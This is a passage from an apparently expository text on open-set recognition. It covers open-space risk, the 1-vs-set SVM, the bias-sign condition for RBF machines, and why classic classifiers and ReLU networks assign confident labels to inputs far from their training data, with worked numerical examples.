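H is the set of functions the program can choose from. V̂ contains the positive training examples, and K̂ contains the negative ones, which come from other known classes. The constant λᵣ weights training error relative to accepted open space. Examples from unknown classes appear only in testing, so the formula accounts for them only through R_O. The empirical risk can be any measure of training error, and the authors prefer the inverse of the F-measure. They also allow hard limits, such as a maximum rate of false acceptances on the training data, though some combinations of limits have no solution.

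To see what each term contributes, suppose that deer fill the upper half of the data disc evenly, equally many foxes fill the lower half, and the program can label one of three regions "deer". The upper half-plane gives no training errors and an open share of 0.99. A strip from the centre line to the top of the data disc also gives no training errors, and its open share is 0.92. The whole data disc has an open share of 0, but every fox is mislabelled, so its empirical risk is 0.5 if each error has a loss of 1.

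Without the open-space term, the half-plane and the strip tie. Without the empirical term, the disc wins, although a small region containing only foxes would do equally well. With both terms and λᵣ = 1, the sums are 0.99 for the half-plane, 0.92 for the strip and 0.50 for the disc, so the program chooses the disc and calls every fox a deer. With λᵣ = 2, the disc's sum rises to 1.00 and the strip wins. The open-space term is a share of volume and the empirical term is a share of errors, and the definition does not specify how to weight them against each other. The upper half of the data disc would score zero on both terms and beat all three candidates at any weight, but no pair of parallel lines can enclose it.

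### The 1-vs-set machine

Scheirer and colleagues introduced the first algorithm built on this objective, the 1-vs-set machine, together with the definition. It is a linear SVM with a second plane parallel to the first, so it accepts only a slab (a strip in two dimensions) instead of a half-space.

Computing R_O directly may be intractable, so the machine works with the thickness of the slab. The program trains an ordinary linear SVM, gives every training example its score w·x + b, and sorts the scores. It then places a near plane A and a far plane Ω so that they just contain the positive examples. If δ⁺ is the thickness needed to contain all of these and δ is the current thickness, the risk of the slab is

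δ/δ⁺ + δ⁺/δ + p_A·ω_A + p_Ω·ω_Ω

The term δ/δ⁺ penalises a slab that is too thick, and δ⁺/δ penalises one that is too thin. Their sum is lowest, at 2, when δ = δ⁺, and doubling or halving the thickness from there raises it to 2.5. The other two terms are the margin spaces ω_A and ω_Ω next to the two planes, multiplied by user-chosen weights p_A and p_Ω. The program adds λᵣ times the empirical risk and runs a greedy search on the total. Each step moves a plane inward or outward to the next training score, using whichever move lowers the total most.

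Suppose four deer have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and five badgers score between 3 and 4. With the two margin terms left out, λᵣ set to 1 and the inverse F-measure as the empirical risk, the slab from 1 to 4 contains all nine animals and has an open-space risk of 2 and an empirical risk of 1.63, for a total of 3.63. The slab from 1 to 3 excludes one deer and every badger, and its total is lower, at 2.17 + 1.17 = 3.33. But as the far plane moves inward from 4, it first excludes the deer at 4 while all five badgers remain inside, which raises the total to about 4.0. A search that accepts only improvements can therefore stop at the slab from 1 to 4.

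After the search, each plane passes through a training example, and a final adjustment moves it away. The authors expect many unknown inputs close to the near plane, but they think further positive examples are more likely beyond the far plane. So they let users tighten the near side and loosen the far side with the same weights, p_A and p_Ω, which they call pressures. If no training example lies beyond the far plane, which they say is relatively common, the plane moves outward by p_Ω times δ⁺. The default p_Ω is 4, so the slab can become about five times as thick as the positive data require. In the example with the deer in the upper half of the disc, this would raise the strip's open share from 0.92 to 0.98, almost the same as the half-plane's. The strip would still cover only about 30 per cent of the outer disc, compared with 50 per cent for the half-plane.

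The machine mostly outperformed ordinary SVMs in its developers' tests on images. *Open Vision*, the project page of the group at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, reports that the machine's original code would have needed weeks for a later comparison, so the group wrote a faster version.

### Two denominators

Scheirer and colleagues justify the slab by arguing that its open-space risk is zero. They cite a result that, as a ball's radius grows, the volume of a slab of fixed thickness divided by the volume of the ball goes to zero. But their definition of open-space risk divides by the volume of the accepted region, which makes the slab's risk go to one. The next table shows both calculations for the half-plane and the central strip of width 1.

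| Outer radius | Half-plane, share of accepted region | Strip, share of accepted region | Half-plane, share of whole disc | Strip, share of whole disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.495 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.500 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 0.999999 | 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.0006 |

At any finite radius, the strip has a lower open-space risk than the half-plane, whether the divisor is the whole disc or the accepted region. As the radius grows, the strip's risk approaches zero if the divisor is the whole disc, while the half-plane's stays near one half. Both risks approach 1 if the divisor is the accepted region, so the strip's advantage disappears.

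The machine's own penalty fits the whole-disc version. A strip of width 2 covers about twice as much open space as one of width 1, so the open space doubles as a share of the whole disc but rises only from 0.90 to 0.92 as a share of the accepted region. Even in an extremely thin central strip, open space would make up 0.90 of the accepted region, because a line through the centre runs 2 units inside the data disc and 18 outside it. Minimising the ratio as defined in the paper would therefore do little to make a strip thin.

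Later writers repeat both versions. Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, divide by the accepted region, as do Bendale and Boult. Geng and colleagues describe the risk as relative to "the overall measure space", and Barcina-Blanco and colleagues also use the total space.

Each denominator works poorly for one kind of region. Dividing by the whole ball is uninformative for bounded regions, because the risk of any region of finite volume tends to zero as the outer radius grows, however far the region extends beyond the data. Dividing by the accepted region avoids this problem, and gives a disc of radius 5 around the data disc a risk of 0.96 whatever the outer radius. But it is uninformative for unbounded regions, because the risk of every accepted region of infinite volume tends to 1.

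*Learning and the Unknown* (Boult, Cruz and colleagues, 2019), a survey by several of the same researchers, describes open-set algorithms as ones that provably keep the risk from unknown classes within a finite bound. Bounding the ratio itself would add no information, since a share of the accepted region can never exceed 1. The bound is informative if it applies to the accepted region. *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* (Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues, 2016) uses this criterion, checking whether the part of open space that receives a known label is bounded. The half-plane and the strip fail this test, as does the 1-vs-set machine, while the data disc passes.

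A bounded acceptance region can still be very large. Sharma and Mourya (2026), in *Beyond the Simplex*, study a classifier that accepts an input if its distance to the nearest class prototype, divided by its average distance to the other prototypes, is at most θ. They prove that the accepted region is bounded for every θ below 1, but with two prototypes and θ = 0.9, it reaches out to nine times the distance between them. In their experiments on photographs and medical images, this ratio typically did worse than scores based on nearest neighbours or logits. Bounding the region avoids the infinite open space that a half-space accepts, but how well a classifier rejects unknown inputs depends on where the boundary lies and what falls inside it.

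Few methods calculate open-space risk. Geng and colleagues call the definition qualitative because the unknown classes are unavailable during training. *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points* (2020) calls it almost impossible to restrict open space directly, and instead limits how far each class can lie from learned points that represent everything outside that class. *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (2024) trains a network to keep a minimum distance between known classes and known unknowns. Either constraint may reduce the open space that a model accepts as known, but the second applies only to the unknowns collected for training.

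### Objections to measuring risk by volume

Volume depends on the choice of features. Suppose an engineer moves every feature vector at a distance r > 1 from the centre to a distance of 2 − 1/r in the same direction. The outer radius shrinks from 10 to 1.9 and the half-plane's open share falls from 0.99 to 0.72, although the classifier still accepts exactly the same photographs.

Bendale and Boult answer part of this objection. They prove that if a classifier's open-space risk is small after a linear change of features, it is also limited in the original space, and that zero risk stays zero. The guarantee weakens if the change discards dimensions, because an accepted region then extends across the whole ball in every discarded direction. Their bound grows by a factor of 2rₒ for each discarded dimension, so with an outer radius of 10 and three discarded dimensions, it grows by a factor of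 8,000. They add that the bounds are generally not tight. The theorem does not cover a deep network's features, because they are a non-linear function of the pixels.

*One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (2020) defines open space by network activation instead of distance. It argues that only a few shallow models have membership scores that fall off in every direction away from the data. For a deep network, it counts a point as open space if the point activates the class's output less than the training examples do, allowing for a margin. This avoids the geometry of balls but has the serious drawback of excluding from open space any input that is far from all the data but activates the output strongly. The original definition was meant to penalise such inputs.

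Replacing infinite space with a large ball also requires choosing the ball's radius. For the half-plane, the risk is 0.75 with an outer radius of 2 and 0.99 with a radius of 10, and nothing in the problem determines which radius is right. A feature space of finite size avoids this choice. Erlygin and colleagues scale every feature vector to length 1, so that all inputs lie on the surface of a sphere. For the unknown identities, they use a uniform density over that surface, which is a proper probability distribution. But the scaling discards the vectors' original lengths, which some of the training methods that van den Bergh and colleagues tested rely on to separate known inputs from unknown ones.

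Fang and colleagues keep the infinite space but drop the assumption that unknown inputs are uniform. They train on artificial unknowns, spread evenly over regions where the known classes have no density. Under certain conditions, a classifier that is optimal for these is also optimal for the real unknowns. The artificial inputs must cover every place where real ones can fall, and the program's family of functions must include one that separates known from unknown perfectly. Given further assumptions, the error from having only n training examples shrinks at a rate close to 1/√n, as in closed-set learning. The result depends mostly on perfect separation, which fails whenever a lynx can look like a fox.

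That case is also the most damaging for open-space risk as a measure. If a fifth of the lynxes have feature vectors inside the data disc, a classifier that accepts the disc will give those lynxes a known label, but its open-space risk will still be zero. The measure also penalises accepting remote regions where no input may ever fall. Such regions make up most of the space of raw pixels, since almost every possible array of pixel values looks like static.

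Scheirer and colleagues call their ratio "only one theoretical possibility". They say a more precise definition could include a loss function and the densities and prior probabilities of the classes, but would need more assumptions because nobody knows these quantities for unknown classes. Their machine uses the two margin terms for unknowns close to the data. The user sets the weights because, they argue, only the user can predict how open the problem is. Known negatives also help, since accepting them raises the empirical risk.

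One could also shrink the radius r of the small balls around the training examples, so that more of the nearby space counts as open. But a new fox never has exactly the same features as one in the training set, so more new foxes fall outside the balls as they shrink. Bendale and Boult prove that a suitable threshold reduces open-space risk to zero for a broad family of classifiers, but acknowledge that the classifier may then generalise little or not at all.

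## Why classic classifiers label inputs far from their training data

Ordinary training minimises only empirical risk, so the label a classifier gives in open space is a by-product of its formula. One can find that label by moving an input ever farther from the training data in one direction and tracking its score.

### Half-spaces and wide margins

A linear classifier for two classes divides the feature space with a plane and assigns the entire half-space on each side to one class. In the earlier example on a line, with foxes at 1 and 2 and deer at 6 and 9, the maximum-margin boundary is at 4 and the score is 0.5x − 2. The deer at 6 scores 1 and the deer at 9 scores 2.5. An input at 1,000 is also labeled "deer", with a score of 498, about 200 times that of the deer at 9. Any minimum score high enough to reject this input would also reject both real deer.

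Softmax converts such scores into confidences close to 1. The linear classifier for fox, deer and badger had a confidence of 0.69 on the four-pixel image. Multiplying all four features by 10 changes the logits to 10.0, 19.3 and 3.0 and raises the confidence to 0.9999. No image has pixels that bright, but many other kinds of feature have no upper limit.

In an example from Scheirer and colleagues, a classifier trained to tell dogs from frogs and birds labels a raccoon "dog". The raccoon lies beyond the dogs in feature space, on the side away from the frogs and birds.

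A wide margin helps prevent a different error, which is mislabeling new examples of the known classes. With the boundary at 4, a new fox can be up to two units more deer-like than any fox in training and still get the right label. This is useful if new foxes scatter around the old ones. But the rule gives an input from an unknown class the label of whichever known class is on the same side of the boundary, at any distance. The width of the gap between foxes and deer is no evidence about what lies at 1,000.

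Adding one training example can also greatly change the boundary's position far from the data. Suppose two foxes have the features (0, 0) and (0, 1) and two deer have (2, 0) and (2, 1). The maximum-margin boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 1. If a third fox at (1, 2) joins the training set, the boundary becomes the slanted line 2x₁ − x₂ = 1.5. Between the original four animals, it moves by at most a quarter of a unit. At x₂ = 100, it moves from x₁ = 1 to x₁ = 50.75, so an input at (20, 100) changes from deer to fox. Scheirer and colleagues show the same effect in a figure.

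### Combining two-class machines

With more than two known classes, an SVM has to combine several two-class machines. The one-vs-one scheme trains a machine for every pair of classes and chooses the class with the most votes. Fox, deer and badger need three machines, and ten classes need 45. The fox–deer machine isn't trained on badgers, so a badger can fall on either side of its boundary, but the other two machines can outvote it. None of the machines is trained on lynxes, yet when the input is a lynx, each still votes for one of its two classes.

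The one-vs-all scheme, which trains one machine per class against the rest, also gives every input a known label if the highest score wins. The system can instead answer "unknown" when all the scores are negative, but this can reject the wrong inputs. Suppose the three animals form tight clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each linear machine accepts a half-plane containing one corner, and the three half-planes together cover everything except a small triangle in the middle. The system therefore rejects inputs in that triangle and accepts every input far from the known animals.

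### Class means and nearest neighbours

A nearest-class-mean classifier stores the average feature vector of each class and assigns an input to the class with the closest mean. The points equally far from two means form a plane, so this classifier is linear too, as *Online Open World Recognition* (2016) notes. If three means lie at 0, 5 and 10 on a line, the middle class gets the interval from 2.5 to 7.5, and the outer classes get everything below and above it. A class has a bounded region only if the other means surround its own. Bendale and Boult's nearest non-outlier algorithm extends the method by placing a ball around each mean and labeling inputs outside all the balls "unknown".

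A nearest-neighbour classifier compares the input with every training example instead of with averages, so its boundaries can bend around the data. But the regions closest to the outermost examples still extend without limit. In the example with deer at 6 and 9, the two nearest neighbours of an input at 1,000 are both deer, so a vote between them is unanimous even though the closer one is 991 units away.

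The distances, unlike the vote, show when an input is far from the training data. A designer can set a limit on the distance to the nearest neighbour, or on the ratio of that distance to the distance of the nearest example from any other class. Mendes Júnior and colleagues report that the ratio worked better in their earlier research. For the input at 1,000, the ratio is 991/998, or 0.993, and it approaches 1 as the input moves farther out. With a limit of 0.9, the classifier accepts inputs on the deer side up to 72 and rejects everything beyond. The accepted region is now bounded, but it still extends far past the last deer at 9.

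### Decision trees and random forests

A decision tree tests one feature at a time, for example whether the first feature exceeds 4, until the input reaches a leaf. The probability of a class in a leaf is its share of the training examples there. For the animals on a line, a single split at 4 is enough. The right-hand leaf contains two deer and no foxes, so the probability of "deer" is 1 everywhere to the right of the split, at 1,000 as well as at 5.

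Any decision tree will label inputs far from its training data. *Manifold Oblique Random Forests* (2019) points out that a tree divides the feature space into finitely many pieces, so at least one piece must be unbounded if the space is. In *Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling*, Dey, LeVine and colleagues (2022) attribute the overconfidence of trees to these unbounded pieces, where the class probability stays constant however far an input is from the training data. A random forest averages many trees, each trained on a random resample of the data. If a point moves outwards in a straight line, it eventually passes its last split in every tree, and the forest's output stays constant from there on.

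A forest also measures how similar two inputs are by how often they end up in the same leaf, a measure called proximity. Proximity can fail to reveal unfamiliar inputs because, according to *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest*, points throughout an unbounded piece can have exactly the same proximities to the training examples. One input can therefore be a thousand times farther from those examples than another and still be rated just as similar to them.

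The same paper tested forests on artificial data from seven clusters in a plane. Three clusters were known classes, and 80 per cent of their points were used for training. The test set contained the rest of their points and all the points from the other four clusters. An ordinary forest labelled every known point correctly and every unknown point wrongly, so its overall accuracy was 35 per cent. It could not get any unknown point right because it had no way to output "unknown". The test did not include a forest with a threshold on its vote share.

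The paper's method keeps the forest's labels but adds a rejection rule. It uses the forest's proximities to learn how much to weight each feature when measuring distance, then applies a distance-ratio rule to several neighbours at once. The next table compares the method with the ordinary forest and with the same ratio rule on unweighted distances.

| Method | Known points named correctly | Unknown points rejected | Overall accuracy |
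|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 100% | 0% | 35.0% |
| Distance ratio alone | 96.6% | 77.5% | 84.2% |
| Forest with weighted distance ratio | 95.9% | 93.0% | 94.0% |

The forest's knowledge of which features matter therefore helped to reject unknown points, once a distance rule could use it.

Some trees avoid the constant outer leaves. A Mondrian forest places its cuts at random, and a further cut would probably separate a distant input from the training data. The prediction averages over the possible cuts, so it returns to the prior, the prediction the model would make without data, as *The Mondrian Process for Machine Learning* (2015) explains. Dey and colleagues replace the constant in each piece with a bell-shaped density and add a small constant to every class, so that far from the data the probabilities return to the classes' overall shares. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in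 Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) puts a Gaussian process, a model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction, in every leaf, so the uncertainty grows as inputs move away from the leaf's training data. All three still need a rule that turns low confidence or high uncertainty into the answer "unknown".

### The RBF kernel and the sign of the bias

An SVM with an RBF kernel behaves differently from a linear one because its kernel measures closeness. As x moves away from all the support vectors, every kernel value in the score Σᵢ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b approaches zero, so the score approaches the bias b.

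Mendes Júnior and colleagues derive a simple condition from this. If b is negative, the score is negative everywhere beyond some distance, so the region with the positive label is bounded. If b is positive, every input beyond some distance gets the positive label. They state the result as a theorem, that the positively labelled open space is bounded if and only if the bias is negative. (LibSVM, a widely used library, subtracts a constant ρ instead of adding b, so there the condition is that ρ is positive.)

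The proof leaves out the borderline case where the bias is exactly zero. The sum then approaches zero from above or below, depending on the training data, and the region may be bounded or unbounded. The authors discuss this case separately, for SVMs without a bias term.

A small example with γ = 1 shows where the sign comes from. One deer is at 0, and two foxes are at −2 and 2. The machine with deer as the positive class has a weight α of 1.37 on the deer, 0.68 on each fox, and a bias of −0.34. It accepts inputs between about −0.94 and 0.94. The machine with foxes as the positive class has the same weights but a bias of +0.34, so it accepts every input outside that interval, however far away.

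In general, swapping the positive and negative labels reverses the sign of the score everywhere. When one class of a two-class machine has a bounded region, the other gets the rest of the space. Bounding all the known classes therefore requires the one-vs-all scheme, in which the rest of the space can mean "not this class", and a rule that answers "unknown" when every score is negative. If the classifier instead picks the class with the highest score, it assigns all distant inputs to the class with the largest bias, even if all the biases are negative.

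Mendes Júnior and colleagues found that, on average across 22 data sets, 98.5 per cent of the one-vs-all machines had a negative bias, compared with 50.3 per cent of the one-vs-one machines. They suggest informally that one-vs-all biases are usually negative because the negatives are numerous and come from several classes, so they tend to surround the positives. An even split is expected for one-vs-one machines because which class in a pair counts as positive is arbitrary. They also think the frequent negative biases explain why other researchers have reported good results with RBF machines in detection, where negatives usually outnumber positives.

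A single machine with a positive bias is enough to make the system's accepted region unbounded. If 98.5 per cent of machines have a negative bias and the signs are independent, a system with twelve known classes has about a one-in-six chance of containing at least one machine with a positive bias. In one of the paper's artificial data sets, a class forms a ring around two others. No negative examples surround the ring, and its machine has a positive bias.

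To enforce the condition, they add a term to the quantity that SVM training minimises:

½ w·w + C Σᵢ ξᵢ + λb

The ξᵢ are the margin violations, C sets the penalty on them, and λ sets the penalty on a high bias. With λ = 0, this is the ordinary soft-margin SVM. The usual algorithm requires the weights of the positive and negative support vectors to have equal totals. With the new term, the positive total must exceed the negative one by λ, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same.

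The table gives the scores from the small example, including those of a fox machine trained with λ = 2.

| Position | Deer machine, λ = 0 | Fox machine, λ = 0 | Fox machine, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the deer) | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 (a fox) | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −0.59 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| 4 | −0.35 | 0.35 | −0.32 |
| 10 | −0.34 | 0.34 | −0.34 |

The two fox machines fit the training examples equally well. But the one with λ = 2 has a bias of −0.34, so its accepted region ends at about 3.2 instead of extending without limit.

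Mendes Júnior and colleagues prove that some value of λ makes the bias negative whenever C is at least 1. They choose λ by testing candidates on held-out data and discarding any that give a non-negative bias. They have no proof that the chosen value keeps the bias negative on the full training set. If it didn't, one would have to raise λ and train again, but this was never necessary in their experiments. Their method ranked first on most of their six measures, with two methods based on extreme-value statistics close behind. One of these two, the earlier method of Jain, Scheirer and Boult, does not guarantee a bounded region, so the guarantee alone does not explain good results.

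### Whether real inputs ever get that far

We can work out how a formula behaves at infinite distance, but real inputs may never come close to that limit. Pixels have a smallest and a largest value, and so do many networks' features. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (2020) proves that if the inputs are bounded and a network combines finitely many bounded functions, its features always permit a classifier with bounded open-space risk. The proof uses a classifier that rejects everything outside a box containing all the feature vectors the network can produce. No input can produce features outside the box, so this classifier meets the formal criterion but never rejects an unknown input.

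Unknown inputs can also lie between the known classes, where a classic classifier's score may be low. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* compared two novelty scores on a public set of gas-sensor readings. A fusion of a neural network, an SVM and a random forest had a higher mean AUROC than distance in feature space, but the difference was not statistically significant. A classifier with an unbounded accepted region can therefore still give useful scores on some real unknowns, and experiments are needed to measure how often the unbounded region causes errors.

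### The Caltech 256 and ImageNet experiments

Scheirer and colleagues ran such experiments in their 2013 paper. They took the training images and the positive test images from Caltech 256, a collection of photographs grouped into object classes, and the negative test images from ImageNet, a much larger collection. Each trial used one class as the positive class and images from a few others as training negatives. Every class was the positive class in five trials.

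| | Universe of 88 classes | Universe of 212 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Positive training images | 70 | 30 |
| Negative training images | 14 from each of 5 classes | 5 from each of 6 classes |
| Positive test images | 30 | 30 |
| Negative test images | 435 from 87 classes | 6,330 from 211 classes |

With so many negatives, accuracy is a poor measure of recognition. A machine that labelled every test image negative would be right on 93.5 per cent of them in the smaller universe and 99.5 per cent in the larger. Scheirer and colleagues give the example of a classifier that finds one of 100 positives and makes no false acceptances among 100,000 negatives. Its accuracy is 99.9 per cent and its precision is 1, but its recall is 0.01, so its F-measure is only about 0.02. They therefore compared the machines by F-measure.

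The experiment compared ordinary SVMs, with linear and RBF kernels, with the 1-vs-set machine, which accepts only inputs that fall in a slab between two planes. Paired t-tests checked whether the average difference between two classifiers on the same trials was larger than chance would explain. The 1-vs-set machines had significantly higher F-measures than the ordinary linear SVMs, at the 5 per cent level, in all but one comparison. The binary version, which starts from an SVM fitted to both positives and negatives, also beat the RBF SVMs in all but one comparison.

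A statistically significant difference can still be small, and the paper plots most of its F-measures instead of listing them. One plot shows the 1-vs-set machine ahead of the linear SVM on all 25 classes, but these are the 25 on which the 1-vs-set machine did best. On 27 of the 88 classes, the one-class version did better than the binary one. The one-class version starts from an SVM fitted to the positives alone and uses the negatives only to place the two planes, so using the few negatives to set the planes' direction may have hurt the binary version on those classes.

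In a further test on the 88 classes, the authors cut the number of negative training classes from 30 to 3, which by their count raised openness from 42 to 82 per cent. (The formula gives these values if all 88 classes count as targets, although each machine had only one target.) The F-measures of all three machines fell. At 82 per cent openness, the 1-vs-set machine made 8,129 fewer false acceptances than the linear SVM and 10,377 fewer than the RBF SVM.

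The RBF machine accepted more unknown inputs than the linear one, even though the region it accepts is usually bounded in one-vs-all training. The kernel's width is a likely reason. The experiment used the library's default γ, which is 1 divided by the number of features. With 3,780 features, the kernel value only falls to 0.37 at a distance of about 61. If the images' feature vectors lie much closer together than that, no test image comes near the region where the kernel vanishes, so the sign of the bias, which determines the label there, has no effect on the result.

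The negative test images came from different classes than most of the training negatives, and also from a different collection with its own style of framing and lighting, so some of the errors may reflect the change of collection. The comparison between the binary machines is more reliable than their absolute scores, because they all had the same training and test images.

The second experiment, on face verification, avoids this confound by using one collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild. The researchers trained classifiers for 12 people, then added up to 82 strangers to the test, which raised openness from 0 to 52 per cent. With no strangers, the ordinary SVM and the 1-vs-set machine had similarly high F-measures. Once strangers were added, a wide gap opened, with the 1-vs-set machine significantly better at every level of openness above zero.

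## Why deep networks are confident about inputs they have never seen

Like the wildlife camera's program, a deep network usually ends in a linear classifier and softmax. High confidence on an unknown input can come from the softmax formula, from how the network extrapolates, or from features that do not capture what is new about the input. Fixing one of these causes may not fix the others.

### What softmax leaves out

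Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A photograph with logits of 2, 0 and 0 for fox, deer and badger therefore gets the same probabilities (0.79, 0.11 and 0.11) as one with logits of 12, 10 and 10. The second photograph may match all three classes far better than the first, but softmax discards that information.

People usually read the output for class k as p(k | x), the probability of that class given the input x. Katanyukul and Nakjai (2021), in *Recognition Awareness*, read it instead as p(k | x, s), where s is the condition that x belongs to one of the known classes. For a known class, the two are related by

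p(k | x) = p(k | x, s) · p(s | x)

Suppose a photograph has a 1 per cent chance of showing one of the known animals, and a 0.79 probability of showing a fox if it does. The probability that it shows a fox is then about 0.008, but the softmax output is still 0.79.

Katanyukul and Nakjai try to recover the missing factor p(s | x) from the logits. They add up an increasing function of each logit and reject the input if the sum is low. This requires an extra assumption, because the softmax ratios determine the class probabilities only up to a common factor, which can differ between inputs and is the factor they need to recover. Training does not determine it either, because the loss depends only on the differences between logits.

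However, softmax alone does not explain high confidence. It could give each of the three animals a probability of 1/3, the closest it can come to "none of these", and a threshold of 0.5 would then reject the photograph. Confidence is high only when the network gives one animal a much larger logit than the others.

### The ReLU theorem

Many networks apply the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, t), between layers. Each unit passes on a positive input unchanged (on) and otherwise outputs 0 (off). While the on-off pattern stays fixed, the network is a chain of weighted sums, so each logit is a single weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A finite network has finitely many on-off patterns, so the input space splits into finitely many flat-sided regions. In region l, the logits are f(x) = Vˡx + aˡ, where the matrix Vˡ has one row of weights per class. Convolutional and residual layers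 keep this form, as do max and average pooling.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a consequence of this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. If no region's matrix Vˡ has two identical rows, then for almost every input x, the confidence at αx tends to 1 as the factor α grows. The set of exceptions has zero volume.

The proof follows the ray αx outwards from the origin. The regions are convex, so the ray can never re-enter one it has left. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one of them. There, the logit of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ is the row of weights for that class, so the logit is a straight line in α with slope vₖ·x. The class with the largest slope eventually overtakes the rest, and its lead grows linearly with α, so its probability tends to 1. Two classes j and k have equal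 slopes only if (vⱼ − vₖ)·x = 0. If their rows differ, the inputs that satisfy this equation form a flat set with no volume.

For example, if the slopes are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the constants are zero, the confidence is 0.37 at α = 1, 0.67 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 100.

The condition can fail, for example, in a tiny network with one input x and two hidden units, max(0, x − 1) and max(0, x − 3). The logit for deer is the first unit minus the second, and the logit for fox is always 0. Beyond x = 3 the two units' slopes cancel, so the logit for deer stays at 2 and the confidence stays at 0.88. But if the weight on the second unit were −0.99 instead of −1, the logit for deer would keep rising, and the confidence at x = 1,000 would be 0.99999. Training is very unlikely to produce an exact cancellation, so Hein and colleagues call their condition very mild. They know of no way to train a network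 that violates it everywhere.

Temperature scaling, a common way to make networks less confident, divides all the logits by a constant T before the softmax. This makes every slope smaller but leaves the steepest one steepest, so the confidence still tends to 1 as α grows. In the example with three slopes, setting T = 10 only means that the confidence reaches 0.99995 at α = 1,000 instead of α = 100. Rejecting low-confidence inputs does not help either, since inputs with large α have some of the highest confidences. Hein and colleagues conclude that only a change to the network's architecture can remove the problem.

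Networks built from radial basis functions behave differently, as SVMs with that kernel do. Hein and colleagues consider logits of the form fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²), with one term for each training example xₗ. Let A be the largest value, over all pairs of classes, of the summed absolute differences between their weights. If the distance r from x to the nearest training example satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) · log( A / log(1 + Kε) )

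then each of the K class probabilities is within ε of 1/K. With three classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, this holds at every distance above about 2.4. This depends on the formula having no bias terms, since a large bias could favour one class far from the data, as in an SVM.

### Real images lie in a box

The theorem requires an unbounded input space, but scaled pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues tested whether their construction matters within this range. They multiplied uniform random noise images by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9 per cent. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), 8.1 for CIFAR-10 (object photographs) and 28.1 for SVHN (house numbers). They then projected the scaled images back into the permitted range, and at least 98.7 per cent of them still had a confidence above 95 per cent. The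 SVHN factor pushes about 96 per cent of random pixel values to the maximum, so many of those images must have been nearly blank. High confidence therefore also occurs within the permitted range, although the theorem does not guarantee it.

Their training method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), lowers confidence on noise directly. Half of every training batch is smoothed noise images. For each one, the program searches for the most confidently classified image that differs from it by at most 0.3 in any pixel, then adjusts the weights to lower that confidence. The table gives the mean confidence of networks trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

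| Test images | Ordinary training | ACET |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (known classes) | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.745 |
| Other ImageNet classes | 0.757 | 0.744 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |

ACET did not raise the error rate on the known classes, and it lowered confidence on noise to 0.1, the minimum for ten classes. It also lowered confidence on house numbers, which were not in the training data. But it barely changed confidence on photographs of other objects, the unknowns a photograph classifier is most likely to receive. These photographs presumably share too much structure with the known ones for training on noise to lower the network's confidence on them. In a network trained on house numbers, by contrast, ACET lowered mean confidence on images of classrooms from 0.722 to 0.148.

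Confidence does not always increase with distance from the training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that a network's predictions often approach a constant as inputs diverge further from the training distribution. This constant is often close to the best prediction possible without any input, which for an ordinary classifier would be the share of each class in the training data. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns the limit along a ray, because real inputs may never approach that limit. The table partly fits this finding. Under ordinary training, all the unknown images had lower mean confidence than the known ones, but it was still at least 0.74, far above 0.1.

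### The familiarity hypothesis

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) offers an explanation that does not depend on distance. It proposes that a network's largest logit is a good score for detecting novel objects mainly because it detects the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. Suppose the camera's network has learned features that respond to antlers, slender legs and brown fur. A deer activates many of them, which raises the logit for deer, while a lynx activates fewer and gets lower logits. The lynx also has tufted ears, but the network may have no feature for these, because it did not need one to tell the known animals apart.

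Confidence can stay high even when the logits fall. If a network gives a fox logits of 12, 2 and 2 and an unknown animal logits of 5, 0 and 0, the top logit drops by more than half, but the confidence only falls from 0.9999 to 0.987. The level of the logits is informative here because of how networks are usually trained. Dietterich and Guyer point out that small initial weights and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, keep the weights for each feature balanced around zero across the classes, although the loss does not require this.

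Several observations support the hypothesis. In earlier experiments they review, novel objects had shorter feature vectors than known ones. Their own network, trained on six classes of CIFAR-10, had on average about ten features with an activation above 1 for images of those classes and about six for images of the other four. In plots of the feature vectors, the known classes formed clusters, and the novel images were mostly in the centre, between the clusters.

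To check that the missing activity came from the object and not its background, they trained a network on eight object classes, including dogs and trains, and held out seven others, including cats and buses. They blurred the object in each image, leaving the background sharp, to see which features responded to the object and whether blurring it lowered or raised their activation. In the novel image with the lowest top logit, weaker activation in features that normally respond to an object and count in favour of the class lowered the logit by a total of 6.2 points. Features that normally have low activation and count against the class lowered it by another 1.1 points, and all the rest by less than 0.2.

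Across all 857 novel images, the first group of features accounted for nearly all the variation in the top logit. The novel images with the highest logits activated these features more strongly than the average known image did. A bus, for example, might activate features that the network learned from trains. Such images are the most likely to receive a confident wrong label, and they were probably common in this test, where the AUROC was only 0.67.

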